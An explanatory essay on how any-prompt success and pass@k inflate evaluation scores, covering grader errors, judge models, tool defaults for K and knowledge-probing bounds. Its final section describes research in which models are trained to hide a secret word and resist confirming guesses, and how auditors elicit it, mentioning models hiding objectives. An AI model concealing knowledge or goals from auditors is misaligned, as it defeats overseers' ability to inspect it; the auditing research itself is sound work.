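For yes-or-no questions, two prompts can guarantee a success. If one asks the model to be sceptical and the other asks it to give the claim the benefit of the doubt, a model that only follows the hint will answer no to the first and yes to the second, and one of those answers must be right.

Weaker slants raise any-prompt success by less. Suppose each of the four prompts makes its favoured letter 70% likely and the other three 10% likely each. Every prompt still scores 25% by itself, but any-prompt success is 78%, about ten points higher than with unslanted guesses.

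### How grading errors build up

Suppose a grader accepts 2% of wrong answers. A question that the model fails under all K prompts still counts as solved if the grader accepts at least one of the K wrong answers, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^K. That is 9.6% at K = 5, 18.3% at K = 10 and 86.7% at K = 100. A model that really solves 60% of the questions with ten prompts would therefore score about 67%.

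False rejections don't offset these false acceptances, because the "any" rule removes nearly all false rejections on questions with several right replies, while false acceptances accumulate across prompts. If the grader also rejects 2% of right answers, a question with three right replies is marked wrong only when the grader rejects all three, which would happen about 8 times in a million.

The calculation assumes that the grader's errors are independent. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, a consistent grader will accept it every time or never, and the chance of a false success stays at 2%. Varied prompts tend to produce different wrong answers, and the grader might wrongly accept any one of them. Similarly, if a test suite misses certain bugs, a larger and more varied batch of programs is more likely to contain one whose only bugs are those the suite misses.

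### Right answers from wrong reasoning

On maths problems, the grader usually compares only the final answer with the key, so a reply with wrong reasoning can be marked correct. Whether that is an error depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to show that the model can solve the problem, a correct answer reached by luck after a wrong derivation shouldn't count.

Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) introduced Google's Minerva models in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They checked by hand the 62-billion-parameter version's solutions to 100 questions from the MATH benchmark, with one greedy solution per question. They estimated that 8% of the solutions with a correct final answer had incomplete or incorrect reasoning. The share was below 5% at the easiest difficulty level and 30% at the hardest.

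With 256 samples per question, they then measured a pass@256 of 84.5%. They read solutions to questions that the majority vote got wrong and for which only one sample was marked correct. About 30% of those samples were false positives. After removing such cases, they estimated that the true pass@256 was above 68%, so flawed solutions may account for up to 16 of the 84.5 points.

Rare successes are more suspect than common ones because accidents make up a larger share of them. Suppose a model reaches the right number by accident in 0.1% of its tries at any problem. Accidents then make up about one in 300 correct replies on a problem that it properly solves in 30% of tries, but one in three on a problem that it solves in only 0.2%. As K grows, a growing share of the gains in any-prompt success comes from problems like the second.

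A later check was more reassuring. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training that rewards correct answers. With enough tries, the untrained models solved more problems than the trained ones. To check whether the extra solutions were accidents, the researchers read every correct reply to the school maths problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries. The untrained model had 25 such problems, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. For the trained model, it was 23 of 25. On the much harder AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 for the untrained model and 4 of 6 for the trained one, leaving aside one ambiguous case.

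The two hand checks measure different things. Lewkowycz and colleagues looked at questions with only one correct sample, so a flawed sample meant a false success. Yue and colleagues looked for at least one sound solution among all the correct replies to a question, which is more likely to turn up when there are several. The models and problems also differ, and 25 problems is a small sample. Both results are compatible with most rare successes on maths problems being real and a sizeable minority being false. Yue and colleagues consider it nearly impossible for a program to pass a full set of unit tests by guesswork, which is a good reason to trust pass@k more for programs than for questions with short answers.

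### Can another model check the reasoning?

Reading thousands of solutions by hand is slow, so some researchers use a second language model to do it. The metric CoT-Pass@k (CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning) counts a reply as correct only if its final answer matches the key and a judge model approves the reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether the judge models detect bad reasoning.

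One experiment started with 720 correct solutions by two Qwen3.5 models to maths problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A script then made four damaged copies of each solution. The first had a number changed in the middle of the reasoning. The second was missing the last quarter of the reasoning but still ended with the correct answer. The third kept the reasoning intact but gave a wrong final answer. The fourth had the same wrong number wherever the correct answer had appeared, so that the reasoning seemed to support the wrong answer. Three judges assessed every version three times, with the majority deciding. The smallest judge, R1-distill, is the one used in the original CoT-Pass@k study.

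| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash accepts | Qwen3.6 accepts | R1-distill accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| Number changed in the reasoning, right answer | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Wrong final answer only | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning had no detectable effect on any judge. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 points, even though it left a visible break. A wrong final answer did lower acceptance by the two larger judges, but by less when the wrong number ran through the whole solution, even though that solution contains more errors. These judges seem mainly to check whether the reasoning agrees with the answer. However, the researchers didn't check by hand whether each changed number affected later steps, and a reader might reasonably excuse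 some of these edits as slips.

CoT-Pass@k first uses the answer key to remove wrong answers, so the bottom two rows don't affect that score directly. They matter more when a judge replaces the key. If a judge had an independent 18% chance of accepting each wrong answer, it would credit 63% of the questions where all five answers were wrong (K = 5). However, the wrong answers in the experiment were near misses attached to good solutions, and ordinary mistakes may be easier to spot.

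The audit also found that, at 64 samples per question, requiring the judge's approval lowered scores by an average of 19.7 points for the older Qwen2.5 models but only 4.1 points for the newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. Part of the reason is that the judge approved 94.8% of the newer models' correct replies, against 61.6% of the older ones'. The "any" rule accounts for the rest, since a question keeps its credit if the judge approves a single correct reply. Even a judge that rejected each correct reply with 90% probability would approve at least one out of 30 about 96% of the time. The rule therefore stays lenient with a judge added, because each extra sample is another chance for approval, just as it is another chance for a grading mistake.

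False rejections can still lower pass@k when one cause affects nearly every reply. Taşaltı and colleagues tested two Qwen3.5 models on English AIME problems in their long-reasoning mode and found that a limit of 16,384 tokens per reply cut off 86.7% of attempts. Replies without a final answer count as wrong, and pass@64 was 40.0%, compared with 96.7% when the limit was four times as high.

### The best wording for one answer or for all

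In all these cases, the model has K chances to give the right answer, and its wrong answers don't count against it. Janeiro and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured how much a similar imbalance raises accuracy when the options are reworded instead of the question.

In their multiple-choice tests, the evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to the text of each option after the question, and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. The model doesn't have to write anything, but the result depends on how the options are worded. In one question about identifying minerals, the right answer was "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile", but a small model gave "Weigh the mineral" the highest probability. When the researchers reworded the right answer as "Streak test", it became the most probable option.

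To separate the effect of wording from that of knowledge, the researchers trained English and Spanish models from scratch, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The Spanish models trained on a language model's translations of the English models' documents, and the researchers matched how efficiently the two sets of models encode text. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter English model on documents translated into Spanish and back. The English models scored up to 3.8 points higher than the Spanish ones under standard scoring, although models trained on the same content should have roughly the same knowledge.

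Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote five alternative wordings for each option. In the researchers' method, ParaEval, every option gets the score of its most probable wording, and the highest-scoring option is the model's answer. For comparison, they also tried giving this advantage to the right option only and to the wrong options only. These are some of the English results:

| Test and model size | Original wording | Best wording for the right option only | Best wording for every option |
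|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, 1 billion | 72.3% | 79.9% | 70.4% |
| ARC-Challenge, 3 billion | 46.9% | 61.3% | 48.3% |
| ARC-Challenge, 8 billion | 54.4% | 68.2% | 56.7% |
| HellaSwag, 1 billion | 44.5% | 50.2% | 41.5% |
| HellaSwag, 8 billion | 54.6% | 60.5% | 51.6% |
| MMLU, 1 billion | 33.3% | 62.5% | 34.0% |
| MMLU, 8 billion | 41.2% | 69.6% | 42.1% |

(ARC consists of school science questions, HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, and MMLU covers school and university subjects.)

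Rewording only the right option always raised the score, and rewording only the wrong ones lowered it, by about 12 or 13 points on ARC and 6 to 10 on HellaSwag. When every option got its best wording, the scores in the table changed by at most about 3 points, some up and some down.

The paper's introduction understates how much a one-sided rule can add to accuracy. It gives a gain of 5 to 8 points, which fits HellaSwag and the smallest model on ARC-Easy, but the main text reports gains of about 8, 14 and 14 points for the three model sizes on ARC. On MMLU, the detailed results show English gains of 27 to 37 points, depending on the model size and on which language model wrote the paraphrases.

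Janeiro and colleagues take the one-sided gain as a sign that many apparent errors are mismatches of phrasing. Some surely are, but much of the gain could come from extra chances alone. Suppose the right option has six wordings and each of three wrong options has one. With random scores, the right option would rank first six times out of nine, or 67%. The smallest model's 62.5% on MMLU is below that. With six wordings for each wrong option and one for the right option, chance accuracy would be 1 in 19, or 5%, and with six for every option it would be the usual 25%. Real scores aren't independent draws, so these figures are only rough guides, but they show why the one-sided MMLU result can't by itself demonstrate hidden knowledge.

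The imbalance also affects large models. In tests of four models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, rewording only the right option raised English scores by 3 to 13 points. Rewording every option changed them by −3.3 to +1.4 points.

ParaEval treats right and wrong answers alike, and it worked as the researchers intended. The gaps between the matched English and Spanish models were about half a point or less. On ARC-Easy, the smallest English model gained 102 correct answers and lost 149. It lost some because the rewording improved clumsy wrong options that had been easy to dismiss. For example, an option about genes that disappear and reappear in later generations became "Genes can skip generations". Averaging over the wordings worked less well, leaving the smallest English model 4.8 points ahead of its Spanish match on ARC-Easy, against 0.3 with the best wording. Taking a maximum is therefore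 fine as long as right and wrong answers get the same treatment. The method also depends on the paraphrases keeping their meaning. The researchers checked only 20 per language by hand, and one of the English ones failed.

An evaluator can apply the same principle to several prompts by taking the highest probability the model gives each option under any prompt, then choosing the option with the highest of these. This doesn't require the answer key, and a slanted prompt helps the letter it favours whether or not that letter is right. If the four slanted prompts favour their letters equally strongly, all four letters tie, and a model with no knowledge scores 25% instead of 100%.

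When only the replies are available, the evaluator can measure how often at least one prompt selects a particular wrong option, just as for the right option. With the slanted prompts, this rate is 100% for every option, right or wrong, and with five random guesses it is 76%. If the model knows many of the answers, at least one prompt will select the right option much more often than any particular wrong one.

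## How the number of prompts is set, and what a default hides

An any-prompt score is hard to interpret without K, the number of prompts tried on each question, because a model that is nearly always wrong can still score high when K is large. Suppose a model scores 70% on a test whose questions are all equally hard, and that the tries are independent. At K = 2, the model must get about 45% of single tries right to reach that score. At K = 5 it needs only 21%, and at K = 100 only 1.2%.

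Evaluators often take K from a software default or an earlier paper rather than choosing it themselves. When they use several wordings of a question, K may simply be the number somebody wrote. It can also differ between questions. An evaluator may generate ten wordings of each question, discard those that change the meaning, and keep nine for one question and four for another. If each wording has an independent 20% chance of success, the first question counts as solved 87% of the time and the second 59%, though the model is equally good at both. Using four wordings for every question would remove the difference.

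### What the tools compute by default

Chen and colleagues' paper on pass@k came with a scoring program for HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. OpenAI's instructions for the scorer give an example with 200 samples per problem. By default, the scorer prints pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100. Hugging Face's *evaluate* library includes a version with the same defaults. Both versions leave out any k larger than the number of samples per problem, so a user who supplies one sample per problem sees only pass@1, while one who supplies 200 sees all three values.

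Two general testing frameworks, Inspect and lm-evaluation-harness, apply the "any" rule only on request. Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can run each question several times (epochs) and averages the question's scores by default, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*. By default, lm-evaluation-harness counts only the first reply to each question, even if the user has asked for 64, according to its *Scoring & Metrics*.

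AISBench's *Accuracy Evaluation Scenarios* describes a tool that can report pass@k alongside average accuracy and the share of questions on which more than half of the replies are right.

Suppose a user collects 100 replies to each question, leaves every other setting alone, and each reply has an independent 20% chance of being right. The tools would be expected to report these scores:

| Tool | Reported by default | Expected score |
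|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | pass@1, pass@10, pass@100 | 20%, 89%, over 99.9% |
| UK AISI (Inspect) | Average over all replies | 20% |
| lm-evaluation-harness | First reply only | 20% |
| AISBench | pass@100, average, majority of replies right | over 99.9%, 20%, under 0.1% |

The settings for a single benchmark can also differ between tools. UK AISI's *HumanEval*, the Inspect version of the Python problems, draws five samples per problem and reports pass@1, pass@2 and pass@5. DeepEval, another testing tool, draws 200 samples for the same benchmark. Depending on the software, the highest HumanEval figure a person quotes could be pass@5 or pass@100.

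In Inspect, K can also change by accident. A task can use the "max" rule, which keeps each question's highest score and so works as an "any" rule when replies are scored as right or wrong. If a later user raises the number of epochs from 5 to 20, K rises to 20. For the model in the table, the expected score would go from 67% to 99%. The "pass_at_5" rule is safer because extra epochs only make the estimate for five tries more precise.

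The names of Inspect's rules are also easy to confuse. With five epochs, "pass_at_5" requires one success, "at_least_5" requires five, and "pass_k_5" gives the chance that all five tries succeed.

### When K and the number of replies are the same

In AISBench, a single setting fixes both k and the number of replies, n. Its default is 1, at which all three scores are equal. AISBench notes that the estimate is much more stable when n is much larger than k, and it works out a pass@2 of 0.9 for a question with three right replies out of five. The current tool can't do that calculation because users can't set n to 5 and k to 2.

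This makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose a test has 100 questions and each try has a 20% chance of success, so the true pass@5 is 67%. With five replies per question, the estimate has a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so about a third of runs would miss the true value by more than that. With 50 replies per question, the standard deviation falls to 1.2 points. But an AISBench user who asks for 50 replies gets pass@50, which for this model is almost exactly 100%, rather than a more precise estimate of pass@5.

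OpenCompass, another evaluation tool, requires at least k replies, so users can collect more and get the more precise estimate. UK AISI's settings for HumanEval use five samples, so the tool can average over five single tries for pass@1 and ten pairs for pass@2, but it has only one group of five for pass@5.

AISBench also suggests target scores without fixing k. For code generation, the target is a pass@k above 0.8, one of several thresholds that AISBench calls hypothetical. A team could meet this target by raising k. A model with a 15% chance of solving each problem on each attempt would score 0.56 at k = 5 and just over 0.8 at k = 10.

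### Five strategy prompts

*UpSkill*, the source of the rule of thumb for correlated tries, is mainly about a training method, and its K is the number of prompts the method uses. The researchers put a label from "Strategy 1" to "Strategy 5" before each question. The labels mean nothing at first, but training rewards the model when its reply depends on the label. One trained model answered in Spanish under one label and in Chinese under another.

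At test time, the model gives one reply per strategy label, and a question counts as solved if any of the five replies is right. *UpSkill* calls this pass@k, but it is any-prompt success at K = 5. Its "pass@1" for models trained with labels is average-prompt accuracy. Models trained without labels get the plain question five times, so their pass@k is the ordinary kind, yet both kinds of score appear in the same column.

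On 500 school maths problems, the untrained Qwen 2.5-7B got 53.4% of single tries right and solved 86.0% of the problems within five tries. After ordinary training that rewarded correct answers, the best version solved 89.8% within five tries. The best version with strategy training solved 93.0%. Going from one try to five added 33 points to the untrained model's score, while strategy training added about 3 points to what ordinary training achieved. A reader who didn't notice that the 93.0% allowed five tries could easily credit strategy training with a much larger gain.

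The researchers also trained models with 10 and 20 strategies and found no gain in pass@k over models without strategy training. They suggest that many school maths problems have only one or two broad solutions, so extra strategies are redundant or unhelpful. That is a sensible reason to train with five labels, but it is unrelated to how many times a user would ask.

In a smaller experiment from the same paper, the choice of K determines which of two training methods scores higher. A tiny model received three digits and had to combine two of them to make the third. With ordinary training it succeeded 79.3% of the time, and five tries were no better than one because it had settled on a single way of answering. With strategy training it succeeded 39.0% of the time with one try and 89.7% with five. Two tries can at most double the 39.0% rate, to 78.0%, so the ordinary model is still ahead at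 K = 2. The strategy-trained model overtakes it at three, four or five tries.

### Arguments for a moderate K

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, argue that very large values of k inflate the score, because more tries give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. They also say that a very large k makes results noisier and models harder to tell apart. They train models on reworded maths questions and test them with up to 32 samples per question. They recommend values of k from 2 to 32, and point out that pass@1 reflects what a user gets from a single query.

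The worry about lucky answers is well founded, as the hand checks of Minerva's rare successes showed. But Le and colleagues offer no experiment to support 32 as the upper limit, and a suitable limit depends on the kind of question. Their tests include the AIME maths competition and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that normally have four options. In 32 tries, random guessing would solve about 3% of the AIME problems but 99.99% of four-option questions.

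The smaller untrained Qwen3 model scored 61.1% on GPQA-Diamond at k = 32. A model that made a new random guess each time would score nearly 100%, so this one can't have been doing that. But that possibility makes 32 a poor choice for multiple-choice questions, even if it is reasonable for AIME.

Some of the same researchers stopped at k = 8 in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, to limit computation. They describe pass@k as a test of whether a correct line of reasoning exists anywhere in the model's output distribution. Eight tries are too few to test that, because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all eight in 92% of cases. The researchers do report results for one, two, four and eight tries, so readers can at least see how the scores rise.

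Both papers tested the untrained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 2024 AIME problems at the same sampling temperature. It scored 10.2% with eight tries and 32.5% with 32, so anyone comparing the papers without checking k would think that one group had a model three times as good. K may not be the only reason for the difference. If the eight-try figure is right, 32 tries should give at most 35%, and would reach that only if all the problems were equally hard for the model, which is unlikely. The competition also has 30 problems, so with eight replies to each, pass@8 should be a multiple of 3.3 points, and 10.2 is not.

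### Choosing K

K should be the number of tries the person using the model would have. Someone who asks a factual question once and accepts the answer has one try, so K is 1 however many wordings the evaluator has prepared. A programmer willing to run ten programs through a test suite has ten tries. For an attacker trying to make a model break its rules, K is the number of attempts before the attacker gives up or the service closes the account.

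Extra tries count only if the user can recognise a success. If the user can't, the relevant score is single-prompt accuracy or majority-vote accuracy, however many tries the model had.

The number of replies or wordings to collect is a separate decision that depends on how precise the estimate needs to be. If users would typically try three wordings, an evaluator could write twenty, test the model on all of them, and use Chen and colleagues' formula to average over every possible group of three. That gives a steadier figure than testing only three wordings, which may not be typical.

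Different users will try different numbers of prompts, which is a good reason to show the whole curve from K = 1 upwards. In the made-up test of five questions, the average scores for one to four prompts are 45%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Suppose half of the users try one prompt, the other half try up to three, and all of them recognise a right answer. Their average success rate would be 57.5%, midway between 45% and 70%. An evaluator who published only the result for K = 4 would report 80%, which is too high for either group.

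Those averages assume that users pick prompts at random from the four. If everyone uses the prompts in the order A, B, C, D, the curve is 40%, 40%, 60%, 80%. In the reverse order it is 40%, 80%, 80%, 80%, because D and C together solve everything the full set solves. A fixed order makes sense for a program that retries with a set list of prompts. In other cases the evaluator should average over all orders, since otherwise the shape of the curve depends on an arbitrary order.

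The evaluator should also choose K before seeing the results. In the three-digit experiment, someone who had seen both models' scores could make either model the winner by reporting K = 1 or K = 5. Choosing K in advance prevents this, and the evaluator can still publish the scores at other values of K for readers whose users have more or fewer tries.

Inspect lets a task report both the average and pass@5 from the same epochs and specify which is the headline figure. The software records that choice in the log with the results, according to UK AISI.

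## Uses for which any-prompt success is the right measure

Evaluators sometimes want to know only whether a model can produce a correct answer at all. A single success out of K prompts may then be the right measure. However, someone who asks a model one question and can't check the reply gains nothing from a correct answer among several wrong ones.

### Estimating what a model knows

A model may learn a fact from one sentence and fail to produce it when a prompt uses different words. For example, Jiang and colleagues point out that a model might have read "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii" and still fail to complete "Barack Obama was born in". They conclude that accuracy with any one prompt is only a lower bound on what a model knows, and that better prompts can raise that bound.

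Their test covered 41 relations, such as a person's religion or a product's manufacturer, with up to 1,000 facts for each. They collected up to 40 prompts per relation, either by extracting the words that link two names in Wikipedia sentences or by translating an existing prompt into German and back. BERT then filled in the missing word. With the prompts from Wikipedia, the two sizes of BERT got these shares of the facts right:

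| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt for each relation | 31.4% | 37.0% |
| Weighted combination of prompts | 38.9% | 43.7% |
| Any prompt right | 50.7% | 54.4% |

The researchers used a separate set of facts to choose each relation's best prompt and the weights for combining prompts. They took a weighted average of the log probabilities that the model gave each possible answer under the different prompts, and chose the answer with the highest average. This method doesn't require the answers to the test questions. On BERT-base, it gained 7.5 of the 19.3 points between the best prompt and any-prompt success, or 39%, and the share was the same on BERT-large. Those points are a real improvement in accuracy because a user could get them on new questions, while the other 61% shows only that some prompt produced the right answer.

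Researchers differ on what kind of bound any-prompt success gives. Jiang and colleagues call it "Oracle" and treat it as an upper bound on what their prompts can achieve. Combining prompts can exceed that bound, though, because an answer that comes second under every prompt can still come first when the prompts' scores are averaged. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, use any-prompt success to approximate the upper limit of the facts a model contains. But a model may contain a fact that none of the prompts brings out, so if every success reflected knowledge, any-prompt success would be a lower bound on knowledge, though a higher one than a single prompt gives.

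Zhao and colleagues had far more prompts, about 263 per fact, which they made by combining 100 templates per relation with alternative names for the subject. They tested Llama3-8B with no examples in the prompt, and again with four example facts in the same template as the question:

| Llama3-8B | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all templates | 34.3% | 72.7% |
| Best template for each relation | 71.0% | 77.3% |
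| Any prompt right | 87.6% | 86.3% |

The examples more than doubled average accuracy but hardly changed any-prompt success. This is a good argument for the "any" rule, because an estimate of what a model has learned shouldn't depend much on how the evaluator formats the question. However, the score would also be stable if 263 chances were enough for most answers to come up by luck. The grading was also lenient, since a reply counted as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere, and without examples only 16% of Llama3-8B's replies were a single word.

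### When lucky answers count as knowledge

The lower-bound argument assumes that a model gets a fact right only if it knows it. If luck can also produce a right answer, any-prompt success may be higher than the share of facts the model knows. Suppose the model can produce a share u of the facts from knowledge, and has a chance L of hitting each of the others by luck within K tries. Its expected any-prompt success, A, is then

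A = u + (1 − u)L, which gives u = (A − L)/(1 − L)

BERT-base has an any-prompt accuracy (A) of 50.7%. If the chance that at least one prompt succeeds on a fact the model doesn't know (L) is 22%, the corrected figure (u) is 37%. If L is 40%, u is only 18%. Jiang and colleagues report 22% accuracy for always giving the most common answer to each relation, but forty prompts that lean towards different common answers could push L well above that. So 50.7% isn't a safe lower bound on BERT's knowledge, whereas u is, as long as the evaluator doesn't underestimate L.

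Jiang and colleagues also scored the test so that each distinct answer counted equally, however common it was. Always giving the most common answer then scores 2.2%, while any-prompt success for BERT-base is 36.2%. But luck can contribute more than 2.2% when there are many prompts. A relation has about 150 different answers on average, so forty prompts that each produced a different fixed answer would cover about 27% of them without any knowledge. Real prompts overlap more in their answers, so the contribution of luck is somewhere between 2.2% and 27%.

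Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) found in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* that BERT relies heavily on common answers. They built a second test with the same 41 relations, in which every answer to a relation was equally common. BERT-large's accuracy with hand-written prompts fell from 30.4% on the original test to 16.5% on the new one. On average, the five most common right answers to a relation covered 8% of the facts in the new test, but BERT's five most common predictions covered 52%. Some of the drop in accuracy may be because the new test's facts are more obscure, but a model that gives the same few answers to half of the questions is mostly guessing.

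Cao and colleagues also looked at the prompts that Jiang and colleagues had extracted from Wikipedia. For the relation between a person and the place where they worked, the model got 40.3% right with "x was born in y" and 11.0% with "x used to work in y". A success with the first prompt may mean that the model knows where the person was born, or just that the prompt favours the cities that are common in the answer key. Any-prompt success wrongly counts either one as knowledge of where the person worked. A bound on knowledge therefore needs prompts that ask for the fact in question.

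Optimising the prompts can widen the gap between any-prompt success and the accuracy of a single prompt or a weighted combination. Jiang and colleagues changed words in their prompts to make the right answers to a set of training facts more probable. On the test facts, any-prompt success rose from 47.9% to 50.8%, but accuracy fell from 31.9% to 30.2% for the best prompt and from 38.1% to 37.5% for the weighted combination. They suspect that some of the new prompts fitted the training facts too closely.

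A prompt can also give away part of the answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models by starting each reply with the first token of the correct answer and letting the model finish it. Among answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. The first token narrows down the possible answers, so the researchers don't treat a correction as proof that the model had stored the fact. As further evidence, they found that the models could also answer most of those questions by reasoning step by step.

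### Making luck unlikely

A single success is much more convincing if the answer is almost impossible to guess. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for identifiers from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical signs and symptoms in which ataxia, for example, is HP:0001251. They drew 50 replies for each of 800 terms and counted one correct reply as "latent knowledge". The catalogue has 18,961 entries, so even a guesser who used only valid identifiers would have about a 0.3% chance of getting a term right in 50 tries.

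They then trained the model on all 800 terms. After 20 passes through the training data, it had learned 98.4% of the terms with latent knowledge and 69.7% of the others. The first group took 2.9 passes on average and the second took 11.4. Judging from the percentages, the first group had only about 60 terms, but the difference is large. Latent knowledge was also the strongest predictor of learning in an analysis that included how often terms and identifiers appear in medical literature, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the difference. One success in 50 therefore predicted later learning, which successes by pure luck would not do.

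Within the latent-knowledge group, the number of correct replies also mattered. The model needed 1.0 passes on average to learn terms for which at least 10% of its 50 replies had been right, and 3.4 passes to learn the others. Recording only whether any reply was right hides this difference.

Another safeguard is to require a prompt to succeed more than once before it counts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each model was given the text leading up to a fact and either completed the sentence or answered a question about the fact. A fact counts as "encoded" if the model gets more than half of eight replies right on at least one of these two tasks. This is any-prompt success at K = 2, with a stricter requirement for each prompt.

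A model with an independent 10% chance of guessing right on each try would get at least one of the 16 replies right 81% of the time, but it would clear the bar in Calderon and colleagues' test less than once in a thousand times. A model that makes the same lucky guess every time would still pass, so the researchers also tried to select facts that a reader couldn't guess from the preceding text.

By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 have encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Calderon and colleagues say that a model "knows" a fact only if it gets more than half of its replies right on each of four questions, two of which reverse the fact. For example, one question might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and its reverse would ask which band played its first gig at that club. When they answered without thinking first, the same models failed to recall 25% to 33% of the facts. The researchers count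 a fact as encoded if any prompt succeeds, but as known only if all of them do. If the two encoding tasks missed many stored facts, some of those facts should count as known but not encoded, and fewer than 0.5% did.

### What one success leaves open

A model that gets a fact right once may not do so again. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and asked them again in other wordings, formats, contexts and languages. They also measured how much the model's internal representation of each question shifted between versions. Even when the representation was relatively stable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 83.8% of the new versions right, compared with 66.3% when it wasn't.

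*KScope* (2025) classifies a model's knowledge by which of the possible answers the model favours. The knowledge is "consistent correct" if the model favours only the right answer, "conflicting correct" if it favours the right answer and some of the wrong ones, and "absent" if it favours all of the possible answers. Given enough prompts, a model in any of these three states would pass an any-prompt test.

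A model may not have a single stock of knowledge to put a bound on. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) found that facts a model learned on one task during training often failed to appear on other tasks, and that different sets of the model's parameters supported different tasks for the same fact. If this is generally true, any-prompt success still shows that a model can produce a fact in at least one setting, but "the model knows it" would be too broad.

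Any-prompt success can also be too low as a measure of what a model has learned, since even a thousand wrong answers don't prove that the model lacks a fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or which label released a record, from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. They then added the right answer to the list and scored every answer with a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity and was trained on other questions. On 9% of the questions, the right answer scored higher than every wrong one, though the model had never produced it. The classifier's ranking is weaker evidence of knowledge than an actual answer, and the researchers used only one wording per question, so another wording might have brought out some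 of these answers.

Any-prompt success is a reasonable estimate of how many facts a model has stored if the answers are hard to guess and the prompts don't give them away. The estimate can still be too high or too low, and it is a lower bound only if it is corrected for lucky guesses.

### Auditing a model for hidden knowledge

An auditor who suspects that a model is concealing something may need only a short list of possibilities, as long as it includes the right one and the auditor has a way to check them. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a word game. The researchers trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each with its own secret word, such as "moon" or "gold". The models learned to give hints without saying the word and to avoid confirming a correct guess. The word never appeared in the training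 conversations, so each model had to learn its word from the hints.

The researchers tried several methods of finding the word, using ten prompts per model and greedy decoding. Their main measure, Pass@10, is the share of the 20 models whose word a method found with at least one of the ten prompts. This is any-prompt success at K = 10, with models in place of questions. They chose it because a person can often check a small number of candidates by hand. They also reported whether the most frequent guess was right (a majority vote) and the accuracy over all prompts.

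| Method | Pass@10 | Majority vote | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word directly | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 17.5% | 0% | 2.37% |
| Completing a set phrase after some play | 70% | 60% | 57.5% |
| Second model guesses from the hints | 95% | 80% | 54.5% |
| Top word from a middle layer | 35% | 25% | 16.5% |
| Top five words from a middle layer | 75% | 20% | 35% |

The choice of measure affects which method looks best. Having the model complete a phrase such as "My secret word is" has slightly higher accuracy than having a second model guess from the hints, but it finds the word for only 14 of the 20 models, while the second model finds it for 19. The second model is clearly the better tool if the auditor can check up to ten guesses per model. Taking only its most frequent guess would give the right word for 16 models, three fewer than checking the whole list.

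The 17.5% for adversarial prompts is the mean of four scores, which is why it isn't a multiple of 5%, as a share of 20 models would be. According to an appendix, the researchers wrote four groups of ten adversarial prompts, which succeeded on 20%, 5%, 15% and 30% of the models. The 17.5% is thus the average result for an auditor who uses one of the groups. An auditor who used all 40 prompts would get the word from at least six models, since one group alone did so, and from as many as 14 if no model produced it for more than one group. The figure for K = 40 is therefore between 30% and 70%. Only 19 of the 800 replies contained the word.

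In the last two rows, the researchers read off the words that a middle layer of the network made most probable, even though the model didn't say them. Taking five words per prompt instead of one raised Pass@10 from 35% to 75%, but it allowed up to 50 guesses per model. The secret words came from a list of 1,000 common nouns, so 50 random words from it would include the right one only 5% of the time, and luck doesn't explain the result. But the auditor may have five times as many candidates to check, which the name Pass@10 doesn't show. The majority vote, which allows no checking, fell from 25% to 20%.

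The auditor could check the list by comparing each candidate with the hints, which could work well for single words. "Moon", for example, obviously fits a hint about a traveller in the night sky with borrowed light. Asking the model wouldn't help, because it has learned not to confirm a correct guess. If a model were hiding an objective, the auditor would have to work out how each candidate objective would affect the model's behaviour and then test for it, which could take days per candidate. Pass@10 assumes that the auditor ends up with the right candidate, so it overstates the auditor's success if the checks are unreliable or there isn't time for all of them.

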